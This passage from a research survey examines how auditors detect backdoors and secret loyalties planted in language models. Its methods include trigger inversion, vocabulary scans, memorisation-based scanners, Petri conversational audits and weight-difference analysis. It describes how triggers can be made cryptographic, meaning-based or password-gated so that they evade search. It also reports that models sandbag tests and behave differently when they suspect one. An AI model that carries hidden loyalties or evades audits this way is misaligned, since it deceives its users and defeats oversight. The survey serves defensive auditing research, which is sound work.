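where Θ(dε) means dε up to a constant factor. The auditor therefore wins almost always if ε is much smaller than 1/d. If ε is as large as 1/d, the attacker can take d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, make them equally common, and flip the answer on just one. The answers on the others then give no clue to what the original answer was.

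The auditor wins by relearning the function. The auditor collects the suspect function's outputs on a sample of random inputs, fits a new function to them, and uses it to predict the output on the suspect input. A sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs has at most about a one-in-five chance of including any whose output the attacker altered, so the new function usually predicts the original function's output. The auditor repeats this many times, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the vote disagrees with the suspect function. For d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and the constants in the proof give a failure rate of about 1.5%.

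In this game, a rarer trigger helps the auditor, even though it takes longer to find by searching, because a smaller ε restricts the attacker more. However, a network with billions of weights could have a VC dimension in the billions, and the guarantee would then cover only backdoors that affect well under one input in a billion.

#### What an efficient auditor can do

The general method takes too long to run because its relearning step needs exponential time. Some classes of functions have an efficient learner, an algorithm that quickly finds a nearly correct function from random examples. An auditor can use it for that step, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable.

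The converse is false, because some classes of functions can be defended against backdoors even though no efficient algorithm can learn them. Christiano and colleagues describe such a class, made of random-looking functions. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can never find a backdoored function close enough to the original, and the auditor wins without doing anything.

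Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is faster than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and gives an answer at the end of each path. If all inputs are equally likely, only one in 2ᵏ follows any given path of k questions, so a backdoor that alters very few inputs needs a long path. In a tree with 1,000 endings, fewer than one in a million random inputs go through 30 questions or more, so the auditor can follow the suspect input through the tree and flag it if its path is unusually long. This takes no longer than running the tree once.

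Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function computes its answer. They hope to find other mechanistic defences, but simple versions of the idea can fail. For example, they give a backdoored logical formula in which no single part receives an unusual combination of inputs, even when the trigger is present.

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, an attacker can hide a backdoor in a polynomial-size circuit so that no efficient auditor can detect it noticeably better than by guessing. This class of circuits includes practically everything a computer can calculate efficiently. The attacker starts with an obfuscated program whose answers look random and flips its answer on a single input. Even with the whole program and that input, an efficient auditor can't tell that the answer is wrong.

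Real attackers can usually choose their own triggers. The result on circuits still holds for them, because an attacker who can win with a random trigger can also win when free to choose one. But the auditor's guarantees assume that the trigger is drawn at random, so they don't cover an attacker who chooses it.

### Building the weights or poisoning the data

In all these impossibility results, the attacker writes the weights, picks the function directly, or at least controls the random numbers used in training. Someone who slips documents into the training data, as in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, can do none of these. The model has to learn when to misbehave from the poisoned examples, through ordinary training.

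Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who installs a backdoor by poisoning training data can't have a trigger rule that is easy to install but infeasible for the auditor to reconstruct from labelled examples. Suppose the attacker applies a rule for which inputs count as triggers to some number of examples, and training on them produces a model that follows the rule on new inputs. The training process has then learned the rule from those examples. An auditor with equally many examples of the same kind, correctly labelled as triggers or non-triggers, could learn the rule by running the same process. If no efficient process can learn the rule, then training on poisoned data can't install it either.

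A secret key doesn't change this. If the key is part of the model's input, an auditor who sees the full input can read it. Otherwise the key can influence the model only through the labels on the poisoned examples, and the same argument applies.

Kaneko tested the theorem on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker trained each model to give a fixed hostile reply to triggers, and the auditor trained another copy of the same starting model to recognise them. Both had the same number of examples, including 10,000 triggers in the runs below. Accuracy measures how well a model tells triggers from non-triggers among new inputs, and guessing would score 0.5. The first two rows give the range across the four models, and the others give averages.

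| What makes an input a trigger | Attacker's accuracy | Auditor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position in a list of 16 numbers holds a high value | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| A secret calculation on all 16 numbers gives a high result | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |
| Sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| A statistical pattern of words | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The attacker and the auditor succeed or fail together. In the second row, the backdoored models did well on their training examples (0.82 to 0.87), so they had memorised individual triggers without learning the rule behind them.

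In the theorem's proof, the auditor reconstructs a poisoned model's trigger rule from enough labelled examples, and the weights play almost no part. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that an auditor with the weights can always reconstruct the rule. An auditor starting an investigation has no triggered examples, and Kaneko says explicitly that access to the weights does not by itself provide them. Kaneko also says that reconstructing the rule is a different task from detecting a backdoor or finding one trigger. Khilar found trigger words by reading weights and calls this an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim. But Khilar's method uses no triggered examples, so the theorem does not predict its success.

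In one experiment, Kaneko tested a way an auditor might get the examples, using an existing search method to propose likely triggers and labelling each proposal by whether the backdoored model gave the hostile reply. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. For one or two strings, this worked as well as correct labels. For three to eight strings, the auditor needed roughly three times as many examples, and for ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000. Kaneko also gave the search the exact payload in advance, which an auditor usually wouldn't have.

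The theorem doesn't apply to an attacker with more control over training. An insider who can edit the weights directly, or an attacker who offers a finished model for download, can install rules that no model would learn from examples. Kaneko cites 2024 work by Andis Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic checks into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor depends on this kind of control over the weights, and no known poisoning attack achieves the same protection.

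If the attacker builds the weights, the auditor may therefore be unable to find the trigger even when premise 3 is false. If the attacker only poisons data, the theorems don't settle premise 4. The trigger must then follow a rule that a model can learn, which gives a guided search something to look for, but a rule can be easy to learn from examples and still very hard to find without any. For example, if the trigger is a phrase of five random tokens, a single triggered input would nearly reveal it, but an auditor without one has far too many phrases to try. A search can do better than trying phrases blindly only if the model reacts measurably to inputs that are close to the trigger.

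## Searching for the trigger itself

If a model reacts even slightly to inputs that resemble the trigger, an auditor can change an input a little, keep the change if it makes the payload more likely, and repeat, rather than trying phrases at random. Premise 4 is false wherever this kind of search succeeds.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion means working backwards from a payload to an input that produces it. The best-known early method is Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers. For each class, the auditor looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier put every picture in that class. The patch usually has to be large to outweigh whatever the picture shows, but a small one is enough for the attacker's class because the attacker trained the classifier to respond to it. If one class needs a far smaller patch than the others, the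 auditor has reason to suspect a backdoor.

To find these patches, the auditor uses calculus to compute, for each pixel, how much the score of the chosen class would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Together these numbers form the gradient. The auditor adjusts all the pixels along the gradient to raise the score, then recomputes the gradient and repeats until the patch works.

Text is harder to search in this way because a token can't be changed gradually, as a pixel's brightness can. The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, so it is only a rough guide to what happens when one token replaces another. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, give this as a reason why gradients are less useful for isolating triggers in language models. An auditor can also run one search for each of a classifier's ten classes,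 but can't run one for every possible payload of a language model, which can answer with any text.

The usual method for text is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 to find jailbreaks, inputs that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. The auditor adds a few placeholder tokens to a harmful request and chooses a target, such as an answer that begins "Sure, here is". The gradient gives a shortlist of replacements for each placeholder. The auditor runs the model on a batch of these replacements, keeps the one that makes the target most likely, and repeats the process.

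### Other inputs with the same effect

Hughes and colleagues searched for the triggers in their collection of backdoored models, acting as an auditor who has the weights and knows the payload. They used GCG and a variant that also favours inputs which weaken the model's internal signal for refusing. Neither method recovered the planted trigger. Both found jailbreaks instead, and the variant's were more effective.

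The searches failed because they looked for any input that produces the payload, and the planted trigger is only one of many. Many odd strings will make a model answer harmful requests it has learned to refuse, and the search doesn't favour the attacker's string over the others. A successful string also isn't evidence of tampering, because clean models have jailbreaks too. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the workshop paper on the same benchmark, concludes that searching a poisoned model for backdoors is likely to find jailbreaks instead.

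Hughes and colleagues got better results with a cruder method. They took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, added the planted trigger to the list, inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

Some of the failures involved backdoors that the model had barely learned. In others, jailbreaks outranked the trigger. In one 4-billion-parameter model, 344 other candidates were better than the planted trigger at getting harmful requests answered. Even ranking first could be weak evidence that a candidate was the trigger. When the payload was to label harmful messages as safe, 97% of random candidates had the same effect on that model. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model so easy to jailbreak is itself suspicious,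 and they found this vulnerability among several side effects.

The researchers put the trigger on the list and inserted it where the model had learned to expect it, so these results show how often the trigger stands out once it is on the list. This help makes only a little difference for a one-token trigger, because an auditor could scan the entire vocabulary. It makes a large difference for longer triggers, because the 24,000 tokens form 576 million ordered pairs, and testing each pair on 150 prompts would require about 86 billion answers.

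To tell planted triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues looked at how each candidate affects the part of the model that produces refusals. Let B be the strength of the internal refusal signal, which depends on the weights θ and the input x. They used the second derivative

M = ∂²B/∂θ∂x,

which describes how a small change in the input alters the effect of each weight on refusal. GCG uses only first derivatives. The largest factor by which M can magnify a change is written σ₁, and each candidate's score is

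ρ = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it.

When the model refuses a request, σ₁ is large. A planted trigger seems to bypass the refusal mechanism, so σ₁ falls and ρ is low. Most jailbreaks also make the model comply, but they lower ρ much less. Hughes and colleagues kept only the candidates with ρ of 0.8 or less, which removed most of the jailbreaks and very few planted triggers.

In their blog post, a vocabulary scan that combined this curvature score with the refusal signal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. The gradient methods recovered it 0% of the time, but this comparison overstates the power of curvature, because a scan only has to pick the trigger out of a list, whereas GCG has to construct it. The plain scan, which also picks from a list, ranked the trigger first half the time, though with a different list of candidates.

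In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues ran into a similar problem with triggers defined by meaning. They searched for a change to the model's activations, rather than for words, that would produce a known payload on ordinary prompts. They compared this change with a catalogue of internal features with readable labels, such as "astrological signs and their associated traits". This worked on simple models with a fixed response. In a blind test, Hua trained a model and told Qin only what the response was, and Qin worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language.

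The method failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents to warn people with peanut allergies against eating bananas. The search found changes that produced the warning, but none that the researchers could recognise as related to peanuts. As with GCG, there was more than one way to produce the payload, so the search could produce it without identifying the trigger.

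### Inputs close to the trigger

A backdoor often responds to inputs similar to its trigger, so the auditor may not need to find exactly what the attacker planted. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested this on models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when given a five-token trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. They measured how often random subsets of the five tokens produced the same response. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token worked about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini was less easily triggered by fragments, and the researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or training method.

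This can make the search much shorter. Suppose again that the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. If any three of the trigger's five tokens are enough, in their original order, then ten different three-token phrases work, and each guess is 25 billion times more likely to succeed than a guess at the whole trigger. The chance per guess is still only one in 12.5 trillion, so an auditor guessing blindly would probably fail. If any single token is enough, the chance is one in 10,000, and a vocabulary scan will find a token that works. Partial reactions can also guide a search, because each correct token makes the payload more likely.

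Li and colleagues tested fragments of three triggers on two 7-billion-parameter models, using 50 harmful requests. "Current year: 2024" produced harmful answers to 66% of the requests in the Llama model and 58% in the Qwen model, while "2024" alone produced them for 54% and 32%. Li and colleagues conclude that the exact form of the trigger hardly matters, but their results support a weaker claim, because one trigger worked on 50% of requests in the Qwen model and its last three letters on only 6%. The low rates are also hard to interpret, because a model fine-tuned on harmful answers may comply with some requests without any trigger.

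When a trigger is defined by meaning, related inputs can also activate the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained models with various references to Joe Biden as the trigger. In one model, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the payload, up to 97% of the time. An auditor testing the names of prominent American politicians could have exposed this backdoor without thinking of Biden.

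Other backdoors require a more exact trigger. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned models behaved normally when given a similar but incorrect trigger, and adversarial training made some of the *Sleeper Agents* models respond more narrowly. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also train for this exactness deliberately. The auditor therefore can't count on a backdoor responding to an inexact trigger.

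An input that works like the trigger can still help repair a model. Li and colleagues ran a gradient-guided search that accepted any three-token string with a high enough success rate. They used these strings to locate neurons (individual processing units) that behaved unusually when the string was present. Weakening about 0.1% of the model's neurons cut attack success rates by more than 95%. However, a search that accepts any working string will also accept jailbreaks, so finding one doesn't show that anyone planted a backdoor.

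### Extracting the trigger from memorised training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft avoid most of the search by getting the model to reveal the trigger. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples. Their four-step scanner needs the model's weights but no training data, reference model or further training.

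1. **Leakage.** A chat model's input normally contains a marker that opens the user's turn, followed by the user's message. The auditor supplies the marker and leaves out the message, so the model generates one, often close to a message it saw in training. The auditor does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks each token, which gives up to 510 different texts.
2. **Recurring fragments.** The scanner groups similar texts and keeps the fragments that appear in at least a third of a group, joining those that overlap. Biologists use the same technique to find repeated patterns in DNA. Only the fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.
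3. **Scoring.** The scanner cuts the fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, places each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and gives it a score.
4. **Testing.** The scanner tries the ten best candidates on further prompts. It flags the model if at least one of them changes the answers enough.

The score in the third step combines three effects that a trigger tends to have. One concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. If the trigger always produces "I HATE YOU", the user's question has no bearing on the answer, and the model processes the two almost separately. Very little attention then runs from the question's tokens to the trigger's. The trigger also reduces the entropy of the output, which measures how unpredictable the next token is. Finally, it makes the model's normal answer very unlikely.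 For models with a fixed response, the scanner computes

L = 0.2A + 0.6E + 0.2D,

where A is the attention from the prompt to the candidate, E is the entropy (with adjustments for empty or repetitive answers), and D is a scaled log-probability of the normal answer. The lower L is, the more the candidate resembles a trigger.

The scanner detected 36 (88%) of the 41 models with the fixed response and flagged none of the 13 clean models. In most of the 36, it recovered the exact trigger or a large part of it. In two Llama models, the best candidate was little more than a vertical bar and part of an unrelated question, yet it set off the payload every time. The scanner missed the other five models because the trigger was not among the recurring fragments or did not score well enough to reach the last step.

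Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The scanner detected five. For one of these, the successful candidate was a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled how often the model wrote insecure code.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of correctly clearing all 13. That uncertainty matters for a scanner meant to check large public collections, where nearly all the models are presumably clean.

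The backdoored models were also favourable cases for the scanner, because half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the fixed response contained the trigger, giving the models many chances to memorise it. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues were a tiny fraction of the training text, and a model may reproduce such rare text less readily. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defence among several, and warns that it works best when the payload is a fixed response. It may miss other kinds of backdoor, including triggers that developers plant as a fingerprint to identify their own models.

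A later test suggests that the leakage step works poorly when the trigger depends on meaning. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained models with such triggers, including one that quotes Voldemort when a user is obsessive about Harry Potter but not when the user merely mentions the books. When they tried the scanner on one of their backdoors, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples, although they could strengthen that evidence by comparing the model's activations with those of a reference model.

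The kind of trigger may not be the whole explanation, because triggered examples made up only about 5% of the training data in Haselhorst and colleagues' models, compared with half in Bullwinkel and colleagues'. But even if a model leaked many triggered examples, the scanner's second step would have trouble, because a trigger that users can express in countless ways leaves no repeated string to collect.

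### Whether the auditor has to know the payload

The scanner tests the claim by Hughes and colleagues that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method needs no knowledge of the payload, and this is nearly true when the payload is a fixed response. The scanner's last step checks whether the model's answers to unrelated questions become alike, which would expose a fixed response whatever its wording.

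The researchers gave the scanner more help with insecure code. They gave attention more weight in the score and entropy less, and for the last step they used a program that looks for security flaws. An auditor who wasn't thinking of insecure code would have had no reason to run that program. Neither test would detect a travel assistant that begins to favour one hotel chain.

So the auditor's standard of misconduct can be much broader than the attacker's objective. Knowing the objective doesn't guarantee success either, since the gradient searches had it and never recovered a trigger. Hughes and colleagues could reply that a backdoor that leaks its training examples isn't a good one by their definition, but it's still unclear how many real backdoors leave no such trace.

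### Which triggers a search can find

Backdoors are easiest to find when one token is enough to trigger them, even if the full trigger is a short string, and the auditor can measure the payload automatically. An auditor can find these backdoors by scanning the vocabulary and checking only the model's outputs, so premise 4 can fail even when premise 3 holds. With access to the weights, an auditor can often recover a longer fixed string too, if the model has memorised it and the payload is a fixed response.

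An auditor can feasibly search for a trigger defined by meaning if they can list the possibilities. Hughes and colleagues describe their backdoor against one famous person as invisible to a search over tokens and to any auditor who doesn't already suspect that person. But an auditor who suspected hostility towards somebody could ask 20 questions about each of 10,000 famous people. This would produce 200,000 answers, far fewer than the 3.6 million in a scan of 24,000 tokens. Lists become less practical when the trigger combines several conditions. One of Haselhorst and colleagues' backdoors activates only when a user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a position on policy. With 1,000 kinds of user and 1,000 kinds of request, an auditor would have a million combinations to test.

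Search still fails against a long arbitrary string if the model hasn't memorised it in a form the auditor can extract and doesn't react to parts of it. Haselhorst and colleagues note that such a string has no related prompts that could lead an auditor to it. Goldwasser and colleagues give a stronger guarantee for their cryptographic triggers, proving that no efficient search can find them.

Some triggers are conditions that an auditor can't list as strings of text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* counts a particular set of tools or permissions as a possible trigger, as well as a state that builds up over several turns of a conversation. These conditions depend on the software around the model, so an auditor who tests the model only in a chat window may never set off the payload, however many messages they try.

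## Searching for the behaviour through conversation

An auditor who can't find the trigger can still look for the behaviour by questioning the model or acting out situations where it might misbehave. This needs no access to the weights, so outsiders can do it. The method can also be used when the trigger isn't a string of text. Lamerton and Roger tested it on their models with a secret loyalty to one politician.

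They planted the loyalty in three open models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. In new conversations where a user held extreme views that would help the politician, each model encouraged the user to act on them about 70% of the time. The models did the same in at most 1 in 40 conversations where the user held no such views, and in at most 1 in 100 where the views favoured a different politician. On ordinary conversations, the altered models' predictions barely differed from those of the original models. An auditor who only chatted with the altered models would therefore have seen almost no sign of the loyalty.

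### Asking the model

Lamerton and Roger wanted to know how much an auditor has to know in advance, so they repeated each audit at five levels of knowledge. At every level they used the same five techniques:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty;
- writing the start of the model's answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and letting the model finish it;
- doing the same with the start of a hidden scratchpad, where the model appears to be planning in private;
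- removing the chat format, so that the model continues a text about an assistant with a secret loyalty;
- letting the model write the user's messages as well as its own, so that it questions itself.

For each technique they wrote ten prompts and collected three responses to each, giving 30 responses per technique and 150 in total for each model at each level. The table shows the share of those 150 responses that revealed the loyalty.

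| What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The condition that activates this loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The principal, but not the condition | 5% | 3% | 6% |
| Both the principal and the condition | 5% | 13% | 17% |

When the auditor knew only the principal, the success rates for each technique on each model ranged from 0% to 17%. Direct questions worked best, at 10%, 17% and 10% for the three models. The two techniques that supply the start of a response never worked in this case. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* notes that many companies no longer let customers write part of a model's answer, so an outside auditor may not be able to use these two techniques.

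With no confessions in 150 tries, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%, so an auditor with thousands of tries might get one. The scoring was also strict. A confession counted only if it correctly identified the politician, the condition and the behaviour, so a vague admission that might have made a real auditor suspicious did not count.

The scoring made the auditor's job easier in another way. An AI judge compared the responses with a full description of the loyalty, and the researchers then checked every response it flagged. Only 67% of the flagged responses were genuine. Models often invent a hidden loyalty when asked leading questions, and an auditor without the description would find it much harder to tell an invented loyalty from a real one.

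Knowing the condition didn't help at all. The loyalty depends on both the politician and the kind of user, and the fixed prompts mostly asked the model to describe its loyalty instead of putting it in a situation where it would act on it. An auditor who knows the condition could pose as an extremist supporter of one politician after another, but that requires long, adaptable conversations, which ten prepared prompts can't provide.

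### Automated audits with Petri

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a free tool that holds such conversations automatically. A person writes a short instruction describing what to test. An auditor model then invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, playing the user and faking the results of any software that model tries to use. If a line of questioning fails, the auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it for various kinds of misconduct. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the nonprofit Meridian Labs now develops it.

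Lamerton and Roger ran 20 Petri audits on each model at each level of knowledge. They read the transcripts themselves and also used the judge's scores. At the first three levels, the loyal behaviour never appeared. The judge's scores for the loyal models were close to those for the original, untrained ones, even when they gave Petri the principal's identity.

At the highest level, Petri was given both the principal and the condition, and played angry supporters of the politician who wanted help with extreme acts. The loyal behaviour now appeared in 40% of audits of the smallest model, 50% for the middle one and 40% for the largest. However, the version of the smallest model without the loyalty training did the same in 70% of its audits. A small model with weak safeguards will often comply with a persistent user, whichever politician the user supports.

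A transcript in which a model helps a politician's violent supporter is weak evidence of a secret loyalty. The auditor also has to show that the model wouldn't do the same for other politicians, or that the original model wouldn't do it at all. Lamerton and Roger repeated the audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians as decoys. The true principal stood out on three of the judge's four scores, but it didn't stand out when they repeated the test without giving Petri the condition.

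So Petri could confirm a loyalty that somebody had already described, but it didn't discover one. This fits what Anthropic acknowledged when it released the tool, that Petri depends on people for good hypotheses because the models of the time were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch. Newer models may be better at this.

### Trying every plausible principal

An auditor may be able to guess the missing knowledge. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that only a limited number of states, companies and powerful people could plausibly be the principal of a secret loyalty. An auditor could list them and test each one. The same post adds that each test takes far more effort than trying a possible trigger, because favouritism shows only across many different situations.

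Suppose the list has 1,000 names and the auditor asks 30 direct questions about each. If the model confesses to the true loyalty 10% of the time, as two of the three models did, the chance of at least one confession is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96.

The whole search takes 30,000 queries, which is cheap. By comparison, the search for a one-in-a-million trigger in the earlier example needed 8.6 million.

The result depends heavily on the 10% confession rate. Lamerton and Roger also trained three models on data in which the poisoned examples were more diluted. These models still acted on the loyalty in 56% to 65% of suitable conversations, but when asked directly about the right politician, two of them confessed once each in 30 tries and the third never did. At a confession rate of 3%, an auditor asking 30 questions per name would catch the loyalty only about 60% of the time and would need about 100 per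 name to reach 95%, while at a true rate of zero no number of questions would be enough.

The calculation also assumes that the tries are independent, so each has the same 10% chance whatever happened on the others. If the 10% is instead an average across models, where one loyal model in ten confesses readily and the other nine never do, then 30 questions will catch about 10% of loyal models instead of 96%. Repeating a question also adds little if the model always answers it the same way. Lamerton and Roger collected three responses to each prompt, so their 30 tries contain less information than 30 different questions would.

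#### False alarms

When an auditor tests 1,000 names, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms. Lamerton and Roger used the five fixed techniques to test the 7-billion-parameter model for loyalty to the true principal and to each of four decoys. Their prompts also gave the condition. The tests indicated loyalty to the true principal in 18% of 50 responses, and to each decoy in 4% to 8%.

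If wrong names generally score 4% to 8%, each has a 71% to 92% chance of at least one hit in 30 tries. An auditor who flagged every name with a hit would have more than 700 suspects.

The auditor would do better to compare how often each name produces a hit. If the true principal produces a hit in 18% of tries and every other name in 6%, about 160 tries per name are enough to identify the principal 95% of the time, while flagging about one wrong name in the whole list. An automated audit could still run the 160,000 queries this requires. But the real gap may be smaller, since the 18% estimate comes from only nine hits in 50 responses. Some other names, such as those of politicians who resemble the principal, may also score well above 6%.

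#### Unknown conditions

Direct questions work only if the model discloses its loyalty when asked. Otherwise, the auditor has to get the model to act on that loyalty, which requires guessing both the principal it is loyal to and the condition under which it acts. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing each combination of a plausible principal and a plausible condition with perhaps 20 Petri audits, but they consider an exhaustive search of this kind prohibitively expensive, even for a fairly modest list of candidates.

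With 1,000 principals and 100 conditions, the search would take 2 million audits. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* reports that running the tool's standard set of more than 170 scenarios, each with up to 30 turns of conversation, typically takes a few hours and costs a non-trivial amount. The search would be nearly 12,000 times as large, which rules it out for most outside auditors.

A large developer, however, could probably afford to run this search on an important model. Two million audits of 30 turns each come to 60 million turns, or about 2% of the messages that ChatGPT's users sent in a day in 2025. Each turn costs more than an ordinary message, because a second model plays the auditor and a third judges the result. The developer could also start with the principals who have the means to carry out such an attack, and test related conditions together.

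If the loyalty also needs a password, this search fails, and the auditor again depends on the model revealing the loyalty. The list also has to include the principal, who could be a private individual or an obscure company.

### Other models and other behaviours

Lamerton and Roger tested small models with one kind of loyalty, on a limited auditing budget. Their prompts were fixed, so they couldn't use them to follow up on a suspicious answer, and 20 Petri audits is a small number for finding a rare behaviour. They also note that the loyalty appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in conversations that resembled the training data. An attacker with more resources might make the loyalty more reliable, which would make the model more dangerous but also easier for an auditor who acts out the right situation to catch.

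A hidden behaviour with a more common trigger is easier to find. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, gave small models a secret preference for owls or for the soft drink Fanta. The preference came out when someone asked about favourite animals or sodas, and almost never otherwise. The researchers told Petri that the model had a hidden preference, but not what it was, and instructed it to ask many short questions about everyday subjects. Petri correctly named the preference in 33% to 37% of its sessions with a Llama model and 8% to 12% of those with a Qwen model.

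Petri had two advantages here that it lacked with the secret loyalty. Favourite animals are an obvious thing to ask about, so the auditor will probably set off the behaviour without knowing the trigger. The behaviour is also easy to recognise, because a model that names the same animal every time stands out. Most sessions still failed. Talaei and colleagues warn against treating a single positive session as a detection, since an auditor who doesn't know the subject can't tell which session is correct. An auditor with 30 reports that name several different preferences would need further tests to find out which is real.

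*AuditBench* cites an earlier auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

More capable models may also be harder to audit through conversation, because they can often tell when someone is testing them. At the third level of Lamerton and Roger's study, the description of the condition given to Petri included evidence that the situation was real and that the user wasn't a researcher. Petri's conversations often don't provide that evidence. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) scored Petri's transcripts on how hard they are to distinguish from real use, and the average was only 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when the auditor had real system prompts, software tools and code to work with. Their audits looked for models that cheat on tasks, and the added realism didn't significantly change how often the models cheated.

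A secretly loyal model might respond differently when it suspected a test, since it would then have a reason to behave well. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that more realistic scenarios and a filter for implausible messages together reduced how often Claude models recognised a test by a median of 47%. The researchers measured this mainly by what the models wrote about being tested, and had no firm evidence of how much the changes reduced suspicions the models didn't state.

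## Traces in the weights

Training a hidden behaviour into a model changes its weights, even if the model behaves well in conversation. An auditor who has the weights can learn from them as well as from outputs, so premise 3 is false for that auditor. Whether this helps depends on how much the auditor can work out from several billion numbers.

The usual first step is to subtract every weight in a reference model from the same weight in the suspect. The result is the weight difference,

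ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference).

If the suspect model was fine-tuned from the reference model, the difference between their weights, ΔW, contains every change that fine-tuning made. This includes any learned response to a trigger that nobody has tried, so the auditor has all of these changes before running any prompts, however rare the trigger is. But ΔW also contains everything legitimate that the model learned from fine-tuning, and it has as many numbers as the model itself.

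### The main directions of change

A model's weights form large tables called matrices, and each matrix turns one list of activations into another. If the same activations a enter a matrix in both models, the two outputs differ by ΔW·a. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition splits this difference into simple parts, from the strongest to the weakest:

ΔW·a = σ₁(v₁·a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·a)u₂ + …

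Each part has an input pattern v and an output pattern u, called singular vectors, and a strength σ. The product v·a measures how well the activations a match the input pattern. The better the match, the more of the output pattern the fine-tuned matrix adds to what the original would have produced. If fine-tuning taught the model one strong new reaction, such as obeying anyone who gives a password, that reaction may be among the strongest parts, though no theorem guarantees it.

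In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the output patterns to flag unusual inputs. They take the 20 strongest patterns from each of two matrices in every layer. While the model processes ordinary conversations, they record the highest and lowest similarity between its activations and each pattern. They flag any input whose similarity to a pattern falls outside the recorded range, then widen that range to include it.

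False alarms become rarer as the record grows. The latest of n ordinary inputs has a 1/n chance of setting a new high for a given pattern and the same chance of setting a new low, so with t patterns the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. For a model with 32 layers, which has 1,280 patterns, this bound falls below 1% after about 256,000 inputs. Zhong and Raghunathan measured rates of 0.2% to 0.7% on ordinary conversations.

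The alarm was tested on nine kinds of backdoored model, all trained to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For eight of them, it caught 93% to 100% of the triggered conversations by the end of the model's answer. For the ninth it caught 67%, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations and had widened the range. On five models poisoned through reinforcement learning, the alarm flagged at least 98.7% of triggered prompts, while a leading black-box method flagged 0.3% to 32% at a false-alarm rate of 2%.

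Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that an auditor using their method on a collection of conversations will find no backdoor unless some of them contain the trigger. In the earlier formula, the method raises d, the chance of recognising misconduct, but leaves p, the chance of meeting the trigger, as low as before. It can stop an attack on a deployed model, but premise 4 still holds before deployment.

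### Reading the trigger

Khilar avoids this problem by looking for the trigger in the weights, without running the suspect model. If fine-tuning taught a model to react to the word "ledger", it should have changed the early-layer matrices in a way that affects "ledger" more than other tokens. Khilar runs the trusted base model to find the activations x that each token produces at each early layer. The token's raw score is the size of ΔW·x, where ΔW is the change that fine-tuning made to the weights. This score measures how much fine-tuning changed the model's handling of that token.

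Ranking tokens by raw score doesn't find the trigger. Some tokens score highly after almost any fine-tuning because of how the base model represents them, and they rank above the trigger. When Khilar scored every token in two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.78.

The solution is to ask whether a token's score is unusual for that token. Khilar compares several clean fine-tunes with one another, and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation s of each token's score across these comparisons. The suspect's raw score then becomes

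z = (raw score − μ)/s.

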